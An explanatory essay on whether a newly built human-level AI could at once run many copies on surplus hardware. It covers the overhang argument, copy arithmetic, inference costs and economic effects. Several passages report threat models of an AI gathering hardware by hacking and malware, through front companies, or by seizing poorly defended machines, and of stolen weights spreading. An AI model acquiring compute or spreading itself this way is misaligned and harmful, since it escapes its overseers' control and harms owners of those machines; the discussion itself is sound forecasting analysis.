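# Hardware overhang and cheap copying: could a new AI immediately run as many copies?

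## The argument and its five premises

Hardware overhang is a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AIs already exist when the software for the first one is finished. The idea comes from a debate about what would happen after the first AI as capable as a person was built. Between about 2000 and 2014, a small group of philosophers and AI researchers argued that such an AI might soon be one of many, because it would be software, which is easy to copy, and the computers to run the copies might already be available.

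The shortest statement of the claim is a paragraph in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), by Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Nick Bostrom, then head of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Both institutes worked on the risks of advanced AI. Muehlhauser and Bostrom suppose that computing power keeps doubling every couple of years (Moore's law), but that the algorithms for human-like general intelligence prove "fiendishly difficult" to find. When the software finally arrives, cheap computers are already plentiful. AIs spread by copying across them and soon outnumber people. Muehlhauser and Bostrom call this a computing overhang. They add that the new minds might run thousands or millions of times faster than human ones, and might communicate and coordinate better.

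Every step of that paragraph is conditional. Muehlhauser and Bostrom describe what could follow if the software came late, but they do not predict that it will. They also distinguish the overhang from recursive self-improvement, their other reason for expecting a sudden change, in which an AI that is good at designing AIs makes itself better at designing them. Copying could cause a sudden change without self-improvement, even if the AI were no cleverer than an ordinary engineer, provided that a billion copies could soon be running.

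The parts of the argument are older than 2014. Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, listed easy copying first among the consequences of human-level AI. The same essay treats hardware and software as separate problems with separate dates. Bostrom expected the best supercomputer to reach even the high estimates of the brain's processing power before 2019, but said only that the software might plausibly come within fifty years. An overhang could develop between those two dates, though the essay doesn't make that argument. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in a 2010 talk that the later the software comes, the more spare hardware will be available to run it. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, included copying among the advantages that a digital mind, meaning any mind that runs on a computer, might have over a human one.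 The argument applies both to AIs built from scratch and to uploads, which are emulations of particular human brains.

### The five premises

The 2014 paragraph runs several claims together. There are five of them, and the conclusion needs them all.

1. A further copy costs almost nothing beyond hardware. Bostrom put the marginal cost of another AI, hardware aside, at close to zero. Sotala sets this against the cost of a new human worker: nine months of gestation, then two or three decades before productive work begins, with a bill in the United States of 216,000 to 252,000 dollars for the first 18 years alone.

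2. Hardware for many copies exists when the first AI is finished. This is the overhang itself. AI Impacts, in *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page from a project on AI forecasting, draws the consequence that as soon as one powerful AI exists, a large number of them probably do. Late software is one way to get there. A more recent version of the argument, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, takes another route: if building an AI needs far more computing power than running it, the end of training frees a great deal of hardware, and that hardware can run many AIs. On this version the software need not be late at all.

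3. That hardware is of a kind that can run a copy. Muehlhauser and Bostrom write of "the hardware base" as though it were all one stuff. But a million computers may have enough processing power between them while no single one can hold the AI, or while the links between them are too slow for them to work as one machine. The premise is easy to overlook because an estimate in total processing power takes it for granted.

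4. The AI or its owner can get the use of that hardware at once. Most computers belong to somebody and are busy with something. Sotala names two ways of getting hold of them. The AI could buy computing power, with money that it earns or through a company that fronts for it, or it could take the machines by hacking and malware. (Sotala's figure of 12,000 copies assumes the illegal way.) An owner might simply move its own machines over from other work.

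5. More copies mean more power. Bostrom expected great numbers of artificial minds to amplify the impact of the first breakthrough. Power here has the sense of what Sotala calls optimization power: an agent's general ability to achieve its goals, which depends on its allies and resources as well as on its intelligence. A thousand copies that get in each other's way might have little more of it than ten. Sotala allows for this, and notes that copying could even be a disadvantage for uploads if they cooperate no better than people do.

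Premises 2, 3 and 4 fit into one line of arithmetic:

N = (H × k × u) / h

The number of copies running is N = Hku/h, where H is all the computing power in the world at the time, k is the share of it that is of the right kind, u is the share of that suitable computing power that the AI or its owner can get within the period in question, and h is the computing power that one copy needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world's computers could in principle run a million copies. If a fifth of that computing power is of the right kind, and the owner can get a twentieth of that fifth in the first month, there are 10,000 copies after a month. Premises 2 to 4 can each be partly true, and weak versions of all three still leave more than one AI, though perhaps too few to cause alarm. Because of premise 1, the formula needs no term for the resources used in making a copy. Premise 5 is about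 the value of having N copies.

Writers on AI use "overhang" in several senses, and *taboo compute overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends avoiding the term or defining it each time. The post's preferred definition is about training, where an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly make the largest training runs larger. The argument about copies concerns running finished AIs, and a world could have one kind of overhang without the other.

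### How a model is trained and run

In 2000 nobody knew what a human-level AI would be made of. Bostrom considered a program modelled on the brain's learning methods, which teachers would have to educate like a toddler, and a neuron-by-neuron scan of a frozen brain. The leading AIs of 2026 are instead neural networks, and how they work determines what counts as a copy and what hardware is needed to run it.

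A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each layer passes numbers to the next through connections whose strengths are the model's parameters, also called its weights. Developers feed the model an enormous amount of text, cut into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The model predicts the next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to improve that prediction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this first stage takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage, post-training, refines the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers. The result is a file of numbers, which is also called "the weights". A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download this file.

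Using the finished model is called inference. The model takes a user's request as tokens, computes the next token, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The weights don't change during this process. Many recent models also write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer. This improves results on hard problems but takes more computation per problem, because the model has to compute every reasoning token too.

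The chips that do this work are called accelerators. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and each has its own fast memory. Large models need several accelerators working together. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its analysis *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumes that Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from China, runs on racks of 72 linked chips.

The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer; FLOP/s is the number of such operations in a second. In inference each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, as Epoch AI counts it, so a token costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training costs about three times as much per token, because the computer must also work backwards through the network to find out how each weight should change. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's methods, gives the resulting rule of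 thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the rule counts only those active parameters.

Training an imaginary model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active, on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives 10 trillion tokens as the order of magnitude for modern language models. The middle of the range that Epoch AI considers typical for large training runs is 40 per cent of an accelerator's peak speed. At that rate, 10,000 accelerators with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would finish the training in 1.5 million seconds, a little over 17 days.

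Running the model takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Epoch AI represents an ordinary request as 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output, which together take 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or about four and a half seconds of one accelerator's time at the same 40 per cent. Real systems have further overheads, including the extra operations that relate each token to earlier ones and the time needed to fetch the weights from memory. At two bytes per parameter, the model file takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary disk.

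### Why the answer matters

If the premises fail, the first human-level AI is a single, very expensive machine, and its owner has to choose which problems to use it on. AI Impacts describes this scenario, in which the software is ready before the hardware to run it has become cheap, so the first powerful AI costs a great deal and such AIs remain rare. If the premises hold, the owner can run many copies and has a workforce. Bostrom suggested in 2000 that economists might come to count such minds as labour instead of capital, and labour that can be copied as quickly as files would be new in economic history.

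The argument also affects how much time there would be to prepare. Sandberg (2010) warned in *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about the talk with Shulman, that most societies will be unprepared if the last missing insight leads almost at once to a great number of AIs. There would be little time to make the AIs docile. Whoever came first would have a large advantage, so competitors would have a reason to skimp on safety. Sotala treats the sudden case as the cautious one to plan for, because it leaves everyone else the least time to prepare. But Sotala also thinks it has perhaps had too much attention, because digital minds that stay weak for years and then gain from a hardware breakthrough are dangerous too.

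Some people conclude from this that powerful AI should be built as early as possible, while running one still takes a sizeable share of the world's computers. There would then be no large stock of idle hardware for it to use, so change would come gradually and people could adapt. According to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave this as a reason for speed in 2023, then undercut it by hurrying to build far more computing hardware.

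The site also rejects the argument on its merits. Gradual change can still be too fast to adapt to. Intelligence rose gradually from chimpanzee level to human level, yet other animals had no time to adjust. An AI that fills a large part of the world's computers might also discover better algorithms and chip designs, and soon afterwards there could be a thousand AIs where there had been one. Whether a first AI could do that is a separate question from whether it can be copied, but the objection shows that an overhang can arise without years of idle hardware. In the formula above, if h falls while H stays the same, computers that were fully occupied with one AI have room for many.

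## What it means to copy a digital mind, and what a copy costs

Premise 1, that a further copy of an AI costs almost nothing beyond hardware, goes back to the essay that Bostrom wrote in 2000 and the journal *Futures* published in 2003. Another 2003 paper, Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same claim, provided there is hardware "available to store" the copies. This condition is odd, because storing an AI is cheaper than running it, and an ordinary disk can hold an AI that none of the available computers could run. The paper also questions whether anyone would want the copies, since it might be more efficient to put all the computing power into one very capable mind.

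Sotala compared the cost and time of copying a digital mind with those of raising a child. The cost comparison is a little unfair, because most of the cost of raising a child is running costs such as food and housing, while Sotala's price for a copy excludes hardware, which is a digital mind's running cost. The time comparison is stronger. Sotala also saw uses for copies besides extra labour. A digital mind could make thousands of copies of itself, alter each one differently, test them for a long time and delete those that turned out no better. An upload could save its state while rested, work until it tired, and then be replaced by a fresh copy of the saved state.

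Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), called this property duplicability and used the slogan "instant intelligence; just add hardware". They also point out that, while a person who learns a skill improves only their own abilities, an AI's owner can replace every older version with one that has learned the skill, giving it to the whole population.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that if an owner can delete a digital mind and immediately run the newest edition on the same machine, there is economic pressure to do so often. Digital minds might then live very short lives, even though nothing in their construction would prevent longer ones. The paper also argues that as long as a digital mind's work pays for another computer, the number of digital minds can grow exponentially until some other resource runs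 short.

### Copies and wages

Before any of these papers appeared, the economist Robin Hanson worked out what cheap copying would do to the labour market in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is offered money to pay for a copy of herself. She would keep her job, spouse and paintings, while the copy would start with only her mind and skills. In this scenario, she agrees whenever the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. The copy needs no schooling, so it can start work at once. If wages are high enough, it can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan.

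So she keeps agreeing. Each new copy lowers the wage a little, and the copying stops only when the wage reaches the least she would accept. Even if most uploads refused such offers, a few who accepted would be enough to fill the market, and a large share of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one person.

Hanson later described to Gizmodo where the wage would end up. In symbols:

w = c + T/n + e

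Here w is the wage for a type of job, c is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one mind, T is the cost of training a mind for that job, n is the number of trained copies, and e is the extra cost of getting two productive minds to compete for the job. Suppose, with invented figures, that training a lawyer costs a million dollars and 100,000 copies are made. Each copy then has to earn back only ten dollars of the training cost, so training hardly affects the wage. If competition is also easy to arrange, the wage is close to the cost of the hardware.

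Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives rough prices for emulating a human brain. The first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Owners would therefore train a few machines intensely and copy only the best. The millions for the first copy would presumably pay for a computer, since the software would already exist.

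The argument depends on competition. Hanson noted in 1994 that a family of copies might agree to limit its numbers and charge well above cost, as software companies do to recover what they spent on development. A company that owned the only human-level AI could do the same. Hanson also saw limits in that copies of one lawyer think alike, which is a handicap in trades that reward creativity, and that newcomers learn much of any job only by working with the people who already do it.

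Hanson's model is Malthusian, meaning the population grows until incomes fall to subsistence. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, calls the Malthusian model a "colossal failure" for humans over the past few centuries, but thinks it would apply to minds as easy to copy as software.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes a related argument without uploads, about AI that can do every human job. Barnett starts from a standard formula for a country's output:

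Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

L is the amount of labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ. Since a is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative, so adding labour lowers the wage if nothing else changes. For example, if a is 0.6, ten times as much labour with the same capital and technology cuts the wage to about 40 per cent of its former level.

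Barnett accepts that AIs would also build factories and invent things, so wages might rise for many years before shortages of land and energy pulled them down. He guesses there is a one in three chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years. In this version, copying is free and hardware is the scarce input, so the number of AIs can grow at least as fast as factories can make new hardware.

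### Stored copies, serving replicas and sessions

In most of these papers a copy is one mind, on its own hardware, doing one job, which is a natural way to think about an upload. For the neural networks of 2026, "copy" can mean three things with very different costs. A stored copy is the weights sitting idle as a file on a disk. A serving replica is one set of weights loaded on enough accelerators to produce output. A session is a separate line of work run on a serving replica, such as a conversation with one user or a programming task.

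Storing a copy costs almost nothing. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which the company's *Kimi K3* page describes as the first open model of its size class. The file takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or a little more than half a byte per parameter. Users may download the model, modify it and run it on their own machines (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*).

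The time needed to send such a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the link. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so a link of 10 gigabits (10¹⁰ bits) a second sends it in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 100 megabits a second, the speed of a modest home connection, the transfer takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

| Speed of the link | 1 terabyte | Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
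| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 35 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 40 gibibytes a second, inside a data centre | 23 seconds | 36 seconds |

The speed in the last row comes from the *open infra index*, where DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, describes its own storage system. It is a peak rate for one node, or server. A cluster of 180 nodes reached a total of 6.6 tebibytes a second, fast enough for all of them to read a terabyte each in about 25 seconds.

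Sites that receive a copy can also send it to others. If every site that has a one-terabyte file keeps passing it on to new sites over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, the number of copies doubles every 13 minutes and exceeds a million in four and a half hours, though running them all would require enough hardware. Only those who have the file can copy it this easily, so a developer that keeps its weights secret is the only one with this advantage unless someone steals them. Hanson expected uploads to be somewhat paranoid about security because the theft of one copy could lead to millions of illicit ones.

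### How many workers one replica makes

A serving replica is expensive because it ties up accelerators, chiefly for their memory, for as long as it runs. But it does the work of many people at once by serving many sessions together. To compute a token, the accelerators have to fetch the model's weights from memory, and when they serve only one session, this takes longer than the arithmetic. They can apply each fetched weight to the next token of many sessions in nearly the same time as for one.

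Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reprints DeepSeek's account of a day of service in February 2025, which shows how many sessions can share one copy of a model's weights. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models generated 168 billion tokens in 24 hours, at an average of 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user. That is 1.9 million tokens a second in total, so on average about 93,000 sessions were producing text at once. The models ran on an average of 227 nodes with eight accelerators each. Even if every node had held a complete set of weights, there would have been only 227 copies, each serving about 400 sessions.

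Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out that each node produces more when more nodes share the work of one model. Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's send each token through only a few of their parts, and every part needs a steady supply of tokens to make good use of the memory it takes up. The cheapest way to run a thousand AI workers is therefore to run a thousand sessions on a large replica. Running a single mind on its own machine, as in the older papers, is very wasteful. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes open-source software for this efficient arrangement that nearly matched DeepSeek's reported output per node, on 12 rented nodes.

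DeepSeek valued its accelerators at 2 dollars an hour each, or 87,072 dollars in total for the day. Spread over 93,000 sessions, that is about four cents per session per hour.

Faster sessions cost more. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* measures R1 on a different accelerator, at 50 tokens a second for each user and with eight tokens read for every one written. A million tokens, read and written combined, cost $0.34 to $0.58, depending on who rents out the chips. A session running continuously at that pace would process 1.6 million tokens an hour, at a cost of $0.55 to $0.94. The most productive set-up that SemiAnalysis measured processed three times as many tokens per accelerator.

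Hanson's book about uploads, *The Age of Em*, describes a similar trade-off. The cost of running an upload is roughly proportional to its speed, so the same money buys one fast mind or many slow ones.

R1 is an early 2025 model and could not take over a contract lawyer's job. But if a model that could do the job cost as little to run, the hardware term in Hanson's wage formula would be less than a dollar an hour.

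### When copies differ

Two sessions on the same replica share every weight and differ only in the text each has read and written so far. The replica keeps intermediate results for each session's earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This cache is the session's working state. It takes up a lot of memory in long sessions, so developers work hard to shrink it. In the model that *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes, several layers of the network share one cache, and most of the numbers in it occupy only four bits each.

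A session is easy to copy too. DeepSeek reports that each new token followed about 5,000 earlier ones on average, or roughly 20 kilobytes of text. Anyone with that text and the same weights can rebuild the session's state. When several sessions begin with the same text, the replica can compute the cache for that text once and reuse it. LMSYS (2026) describes an index that tracks these shared beginnings in a recent model with several kinds of cache. On the day DeepSeek's report covers, 56 per cent of input tokens were already in a cache on disk.

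An owner can therefore have one session read all the documents in a legal case, then branch it into a hundred sessions that have all read them. These sessions start out identical and then diverge. Hanson expected the same of uploads, and foresaw a "zoo" of near-copies that would raise awkward legal questions, such as which of them to punish for a crime that one committed.

It is harder to say whether the hundred sessions are a hundred minds. Accelerators interweave the computations for many conversations, and Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, considers what follows from this if one conversation, run alone, would be conscious. Shiller finds it coherent to hold either that the cluster can contain many minds or that it contains at most one, and sees no clear way to choose between these views.

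Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively hold that two runs of one program produce twice as much experience as one run. They add that related copies of an AI may be closer to each other than a person is to their self of decades earlier, so copies might share rights and responsibilities. The number of minds matters a great deal for ethics but much less for the argument about an AI workforce, since a hundred sessions can draft a hundred contracts either way.

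Copies that keep learning need more accelerator memory than copies whose weights stay fixed. Sessions can share a replica because none of them changes the weights. Anything learned in a session stays in its history, which has a maximum length of a million tokens for Kimi K3. If each worker instead learned as people do, by lasting changes to its own network, its weights would soon differ from everyone else's and it would need its own replica. For 400 such workers based on Kimi K3, the accelerators would have to hold 624 terabytes of weights instead of 1.56.

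Uploads would be like this from the start, because brains change as they learn. The older picture of one mind per machine is therefore about right for them. Copying also can't combine what different learners know. If one copy has learned tax law and another has learned patent law, overwriting the second with the first leaves two copies that know tax law and loses the patent law. Sotala's transferable skills would solve this only to the extent that a skill forms a separate module.

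Whether a fine-tuned variant (a model given further training for a particular job) needs its own replica depends on how that training was done. If it changed all the weights, the result is another full-sized file that needs its own replica. A common alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which desigeek (2026) lists among the techniques for serving models at scale. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional numbers. For example, a table of weights with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns contains about 67 million numbers. LoRA adds a correction to it, which is the product of two thin tables. If these are 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192, they contain about 262,000 numbers together, or 1/256 as many. A replica can keep many such corrections in memory beside a single set of the original weights, so the tax lawyer and the patent lawyer can share the hardware if small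 corrections can hold what each has learned.

Premise 1 is therefore true of the file, and nearly true of training, since an owner pays for training once and spreads the cost over every copy. The remaining cost is running the AI, and it rises in large steps. The first session needs enough accelerators for a whole replica, while the next few hundred sessions add very little cost. In the formula N = Hku/h, the value of h depends on what counts as a copy. If the weights stay fixed, h is the computing power of a replica divided by the number of sessions it serves. If every copy has to learn for itself, h is the computing power of a whole replica, and the same hardware supports several hundred times fewer copies.

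## Hardware overhang: why late software would mean many copies

Premise 2 is that enough hardware to run many copies exists when the first AI is finished. This depends on what delayed the AI. If its makers were waiting for faster computers, they will start it on the first machine that can run it at all, with no capacity left for a second copy. If they were waiting for an idea, computers kept improving in the meantime, so there could be enough capacity for many copies.

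### Shulman and Sandberg's argument

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) start from an older argument that Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and other AI researchers used to predict human-level AI by about the middle of this century. The "singularity" is an intelligence explosion, in which human-level AI leads fairly quickly to AI far more capable than all of humanity.

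Sandberg's blog post about the talk, *Why early singularities are softer*, sets out the older argument in steps. Moore's law produces cheap computers with the processing power of a brain by, say, 2040. Within 30 years of that, somebody uses them to build a human-level AI, which sets off an intelligence explosion by 2070. Sandberg finds the forecast about computers plausible and the explosion moderately plausible, partly because a skilled AI can be copied and run fast. Critics usually attack the step in between, because people can have a fast computer without knowing how to write an AI for it.

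Much of the talk was therefore about whether better hardware had made AI better. In many fields the link was weak. Hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, and the growth of the computer industry had drawn more clever people into the subject, but better software often brought bigger improvements. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but the intelligence of AI had grown far less.

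Sandberg argues that some research has to happen in sequence. An experiment takes time to design and carry out, and nobody can take the next step until the results are in. So 10,000 people working on a problem for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working on it for ten, although the total effort is the same. If this is what limits AI, progress will be slow and irregular, and more money or faster chips will do little to speed it up.

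The number of copies that can run at first depends on how much hardware exists when the first human-level AI runs. If hardware is the bottleneck, that AI will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, on some future equivalent of Google's servers or a leading supercomputer. They won't have spare computers to run many copies. An intelligence explosion may still happen, but the supply of new hardware will limit its speed.

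If software is the bottleneck, hardware becomes powerful enough to run one human-level AI and keeps improving for years while researchers are stuck on the software. When they succeed, they have far more computing power than one such AI needs, and they can immediately use the surplus to run many copies, or a faster or larger version.

Sandberg concludes that an optimist about software should expect AI to arrive early and its effects to grow at first at about the pace of Moore's law, while a pessimist should expect a late and very sharp change. Sandberg thinks it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth change.

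Even if the software came late, the change might not be sharp. Hardware might stop improving, so that a longer wait for the software would not add to the surplus. Or the software might improve in many small steps. By the time an AI reached human level, computers everywhere would already be running AIs that were nearly as good. Their owners could replace these with the new one and have a huge number of copies overnight, but the world would not change much. Late software would cause a sharp change only if the AIs that came just before the first human-level one were much less useful.

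### The arithmetic of a delay

The formula in the first section, N = Hku/h, has terms for how much of the hardware is suitable and how much of it the owner can get. If all of it is suitable and the owner already has it, both terms equal 1, and what remains is

N = H / h

where H is the hardware available and h is the hardware that one mind needs. Let t be the number of years between the day when the hardware is just sufficient for one mind and the day when the software is ready, and let d be the time in which hardware doubles. If h stays the same, then

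N = 2^(t/d)

For example, if the software is 20 years late and computing power per dollar doubles every two years, there have been ten doublings. The makers can run 2¹⁰, or 1,024, copies on a budget that would have paid for one copy 20 years earlier.

| Delay in the software | Hardware doubles every 18 months | Every 2 years | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 years | 100 | 32 | 10 |
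| 20 years | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 30 years | 1 million | 33,000 | 1,000 |

The number of copies is very sensitive to the doubling time, because the doubling time is in the exponent. After a 20-year delay, doubling every three years gives about a hundred copies, while doubling every 18 months gives about ten thousand.

Late software means that many copies can start at once, but it doesn't increase the number that can run in any given year. Suppose again that hardware doubles every two years, and that it is first sufficient for one mind in year 0. If the software is ready by then, there is one copy in year 0, two in year 2, 32 in year 10 and 1,024 in year 20. If the software arrives only in year 20, there are no copies until then and 1,024 at once. The number in year 20 is the same, but with early software people have had 20 years to get used to AIs and make laws about them. The danger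 in an overhang is mostly that people lack this warning. If the early AIs helped to build computers, early software would even lead to more copies by year 20.

The surplus hardware could also be used to run an AI faster instead of running more copies. Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, a short paper that cites Shulman and Sandberg, put speed first. If software is the bottleneck, the hardware may already be good enough to run AIs at far more than human speed when the software arrives. But a thousand times the hardware makes one mind a thousand times faster only if its work can be split among that many processors, and a step that depends on another's result can't start until that result is ready. Copies avoid this problem because each runs separately.

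Nobody knows h, so it is hard to say when the delay begins. One approach is to use the human brain as a benchmark. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) estimates when a computer will perform as many computations per second as a brain at no greater cost than running a brain. It gives a 30 per cent chance that this had already happened, 45 per cent that it happens by 2040, and 25 per cent that it happens later. AI Impacts has little confidence in these numbers. The test is also strict, because a government or a large company could afford to run the first AI at a thousand times the cost of a brain. If the price of computing halves every two years, hardware reaches that point 20 years before it passes the test.

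Sandberg also considered how to respond if software is the limit, since the hardware surplus would then grow every year until AI arrived. Researchers could learn to recognise the danger, and governments could create incentives against arms races or even deliberately slow Moore's law. Sandberg doubted that anyone would maintain expensive protections against an event that seemed unlikely, or would want slower computers. Another option was to speed up work on uploads, in the hope that hardware would be the limit there, but uploads would also arrive with a hardware overhang if neuroscience turned out to be the hard part.

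Faster hardware progress could raise or lower the number of copies. *Superintelligence 27*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), notes that it enlarges the overhang but also makes AI arrive sooner, since developers with more computing power need less understanding and can rely more on brute force. In the formula, both d and t become shorter.

### From Yudkowsky to AI Impacts

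The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about a hardware overhang two years before the Munich talk, in a debate with Robin Hanson about how quickly an AI could improve itself. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines an AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves its own program so slowly that its planned changes will take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a great many, which gives the same program thousands of times more hardware. Yudkowsky supposes that 10,000 times the computing power might make the AI's self-improvement only ten times faster, which would still be a large change. For comparison, the brains of human ancestors took about five million years to grow fivefold.

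Yudkowsky applies the word "overhang" to the speed of single steps. A processor of the time went through two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. Neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that anything the brain does in real time must take fewer than a hundred sequential steps. Yudkowsky suspected that much of the brain's enormous parallelism only makes up for this slowness. He also suspected that a medium-sized cluster with the right program could think much faster than a person, even with less total computing power than a brain. On this view, hardware was far ahead of the theory of AI, and a correct theory would cause a sudden jump in AI capability.

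So in 2008 the surplus was mainly seen as a way to make one mind faster or better at improving itself. Running many copies is a simpler use. Yudkowsky's 10,000-fold increase makes self-improvement only ten times faster, but it is enough to run 10,000 copies of the existing AI without any further discoveries.

The fourth chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, treats the rate at which an AI improves as the effort that goes into improving it divided by recalcitrance, which is how hard it is to get an improvement from a given amount of effort. Bostrom expects low recalcitrance for hardware once human-level software exists, because twice the money buys twice the computers, which can run twice as many copies. Cloud computing also removes the wait for delivery.

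Running more copies becomes less profitable over time. If many investors want to run digital minds, they bid up the price of computers until one more copy costs about as much as it earns. A project that alone had the technology might pay less. Later, manufacturers build new factories, and chips designed for digital minds might improve performance by a factor of ten or a hundred. Bostrom calls the early stage a hardware overhang, in which enough computing power may already exist "to run vast numbers of copies at great speed".

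Bostrom also noted that the size of the overhang depends on what hardware the first AI needs. A million dollars could pay for thousands of copies of an AI that runs on a personal computer. If the AI needed a supercomputer that cost 200 million dollars, the same money would buy only one two-hundredth of the hardware for a second copy. Shulman and Sandberg expected the first AI to need a supercomputer if hardware was the bottleneck.

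A broader 2018 definition from AI Impacts covers any large stock of hardware that people could turn over to powerful AIs once the software exists. This includes computers that are busy serving web pages, forecasting the weather or running weaker AIs, provided that someone can switch them to the new work.

### Other uses of the word

Muehlhauser and Bostrom used "computing overhang" to mean surplus hardware, or a large total supply (H). LessWrong's entry of the same name uses the term for a situation in which new algorithms use existing computers far more efficiently than the old ones did, which reduces the hardware each copy needs (h). Either kind of overhang can increase the number of copies that can run from one to a thousand.

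The entry's example comes from a 2010 report by science advisers to the US president. Computers solved a standard production-planning problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. Over those 15 years, hardware speed doubled every 18 months, while algorithms halved the work about once a year. A similar improvement in the software of a digital mind would let the hardware that used to run one copy run 43,000. But production planning is a well-defined mathematical problem, and the software for a mind may not be able to improve as much. Hardware growth is also easier to foresee, because anyone can count chip factories and data centres, whereas a better algorithm may be known only to the people who found it.

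More efficient software could also arrive after the first human-level AI, with the AI's help. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a world in which AI can do all the work of AI research and the amount of hardware stays fixed. Better software alone could plausibly still make progress faster and faster. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes for its simulation that efficiency could improve by a further 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or between a millionfold and ten-quadrillionfold. If three of those orders of magnitude went into reducing the computing power each copy needs, the same hardware could run a thousand times as many copies. But developers might prefer to use the gains to make each AI more capable.

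Bostrom's chapter also describes a content overhang, a surplus of things to learn. An AI that read with roughly a ten-year-old's comprehension, but enormously faster, could master the entire Library of Congress within a few weeks and would then know far more than any person. This would make each copy more capable but not increase the number of copies. Bostrom also mentions an algorithm overhang, in which improvements to the AI's program are ready for it to adopt, but he thinks this is less likely.

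People who discuss a pause in AI development use "overhang" in another sense. Suppose governments forbid large training runs for four years while chipmakers keep working, and the largest run a developer could afford doubles in size every year. When the ban ends, developers can immediately train a model with 16 times as much computing power as the last one before the ban. Progress that would have taken four years might then come in one step. This is close to the definition preferred in the LessWrong post that recommends avoiding the word. As in Shulman and Sandberg's case, something other than hardware holds AI back while hardware accumulates. But here the surplus is for training a better model, and if the law forbids only training, developers can use the new chips to run existing models during the ban. The number of copies would then grow before the jump in training.

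### Would developers leave hardware unused?

The calculation of 1,024 copies assumes that developers spend 20 years with far more computing power than they need and still can't build the AI. Critics of Bostrom's book found this hard to believe. In *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's 2014 discussion of the fourth chapter, one commenter asks why the AI that reads the whole library in a few weeks would not already have read most of the internet while learning to read. The commenter argues that, by the same reasoning, if hardware is cheap and useful and can partly make up for poor software, a serious project would already be using a lot of it.

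Fodor makes the same objection in *Critique of Superintelligence*, a series of posts on a forum for effective altruists. Any AI that showed promise would already be running on about as much hardware as its developers could plausibly get. An overhang would require researchers to pass up the gains from more hardware for years, then scale up just when almost no development was left to do. Fodor adds that scarce hardware makes testing and tuning take a long time, which slows development further.

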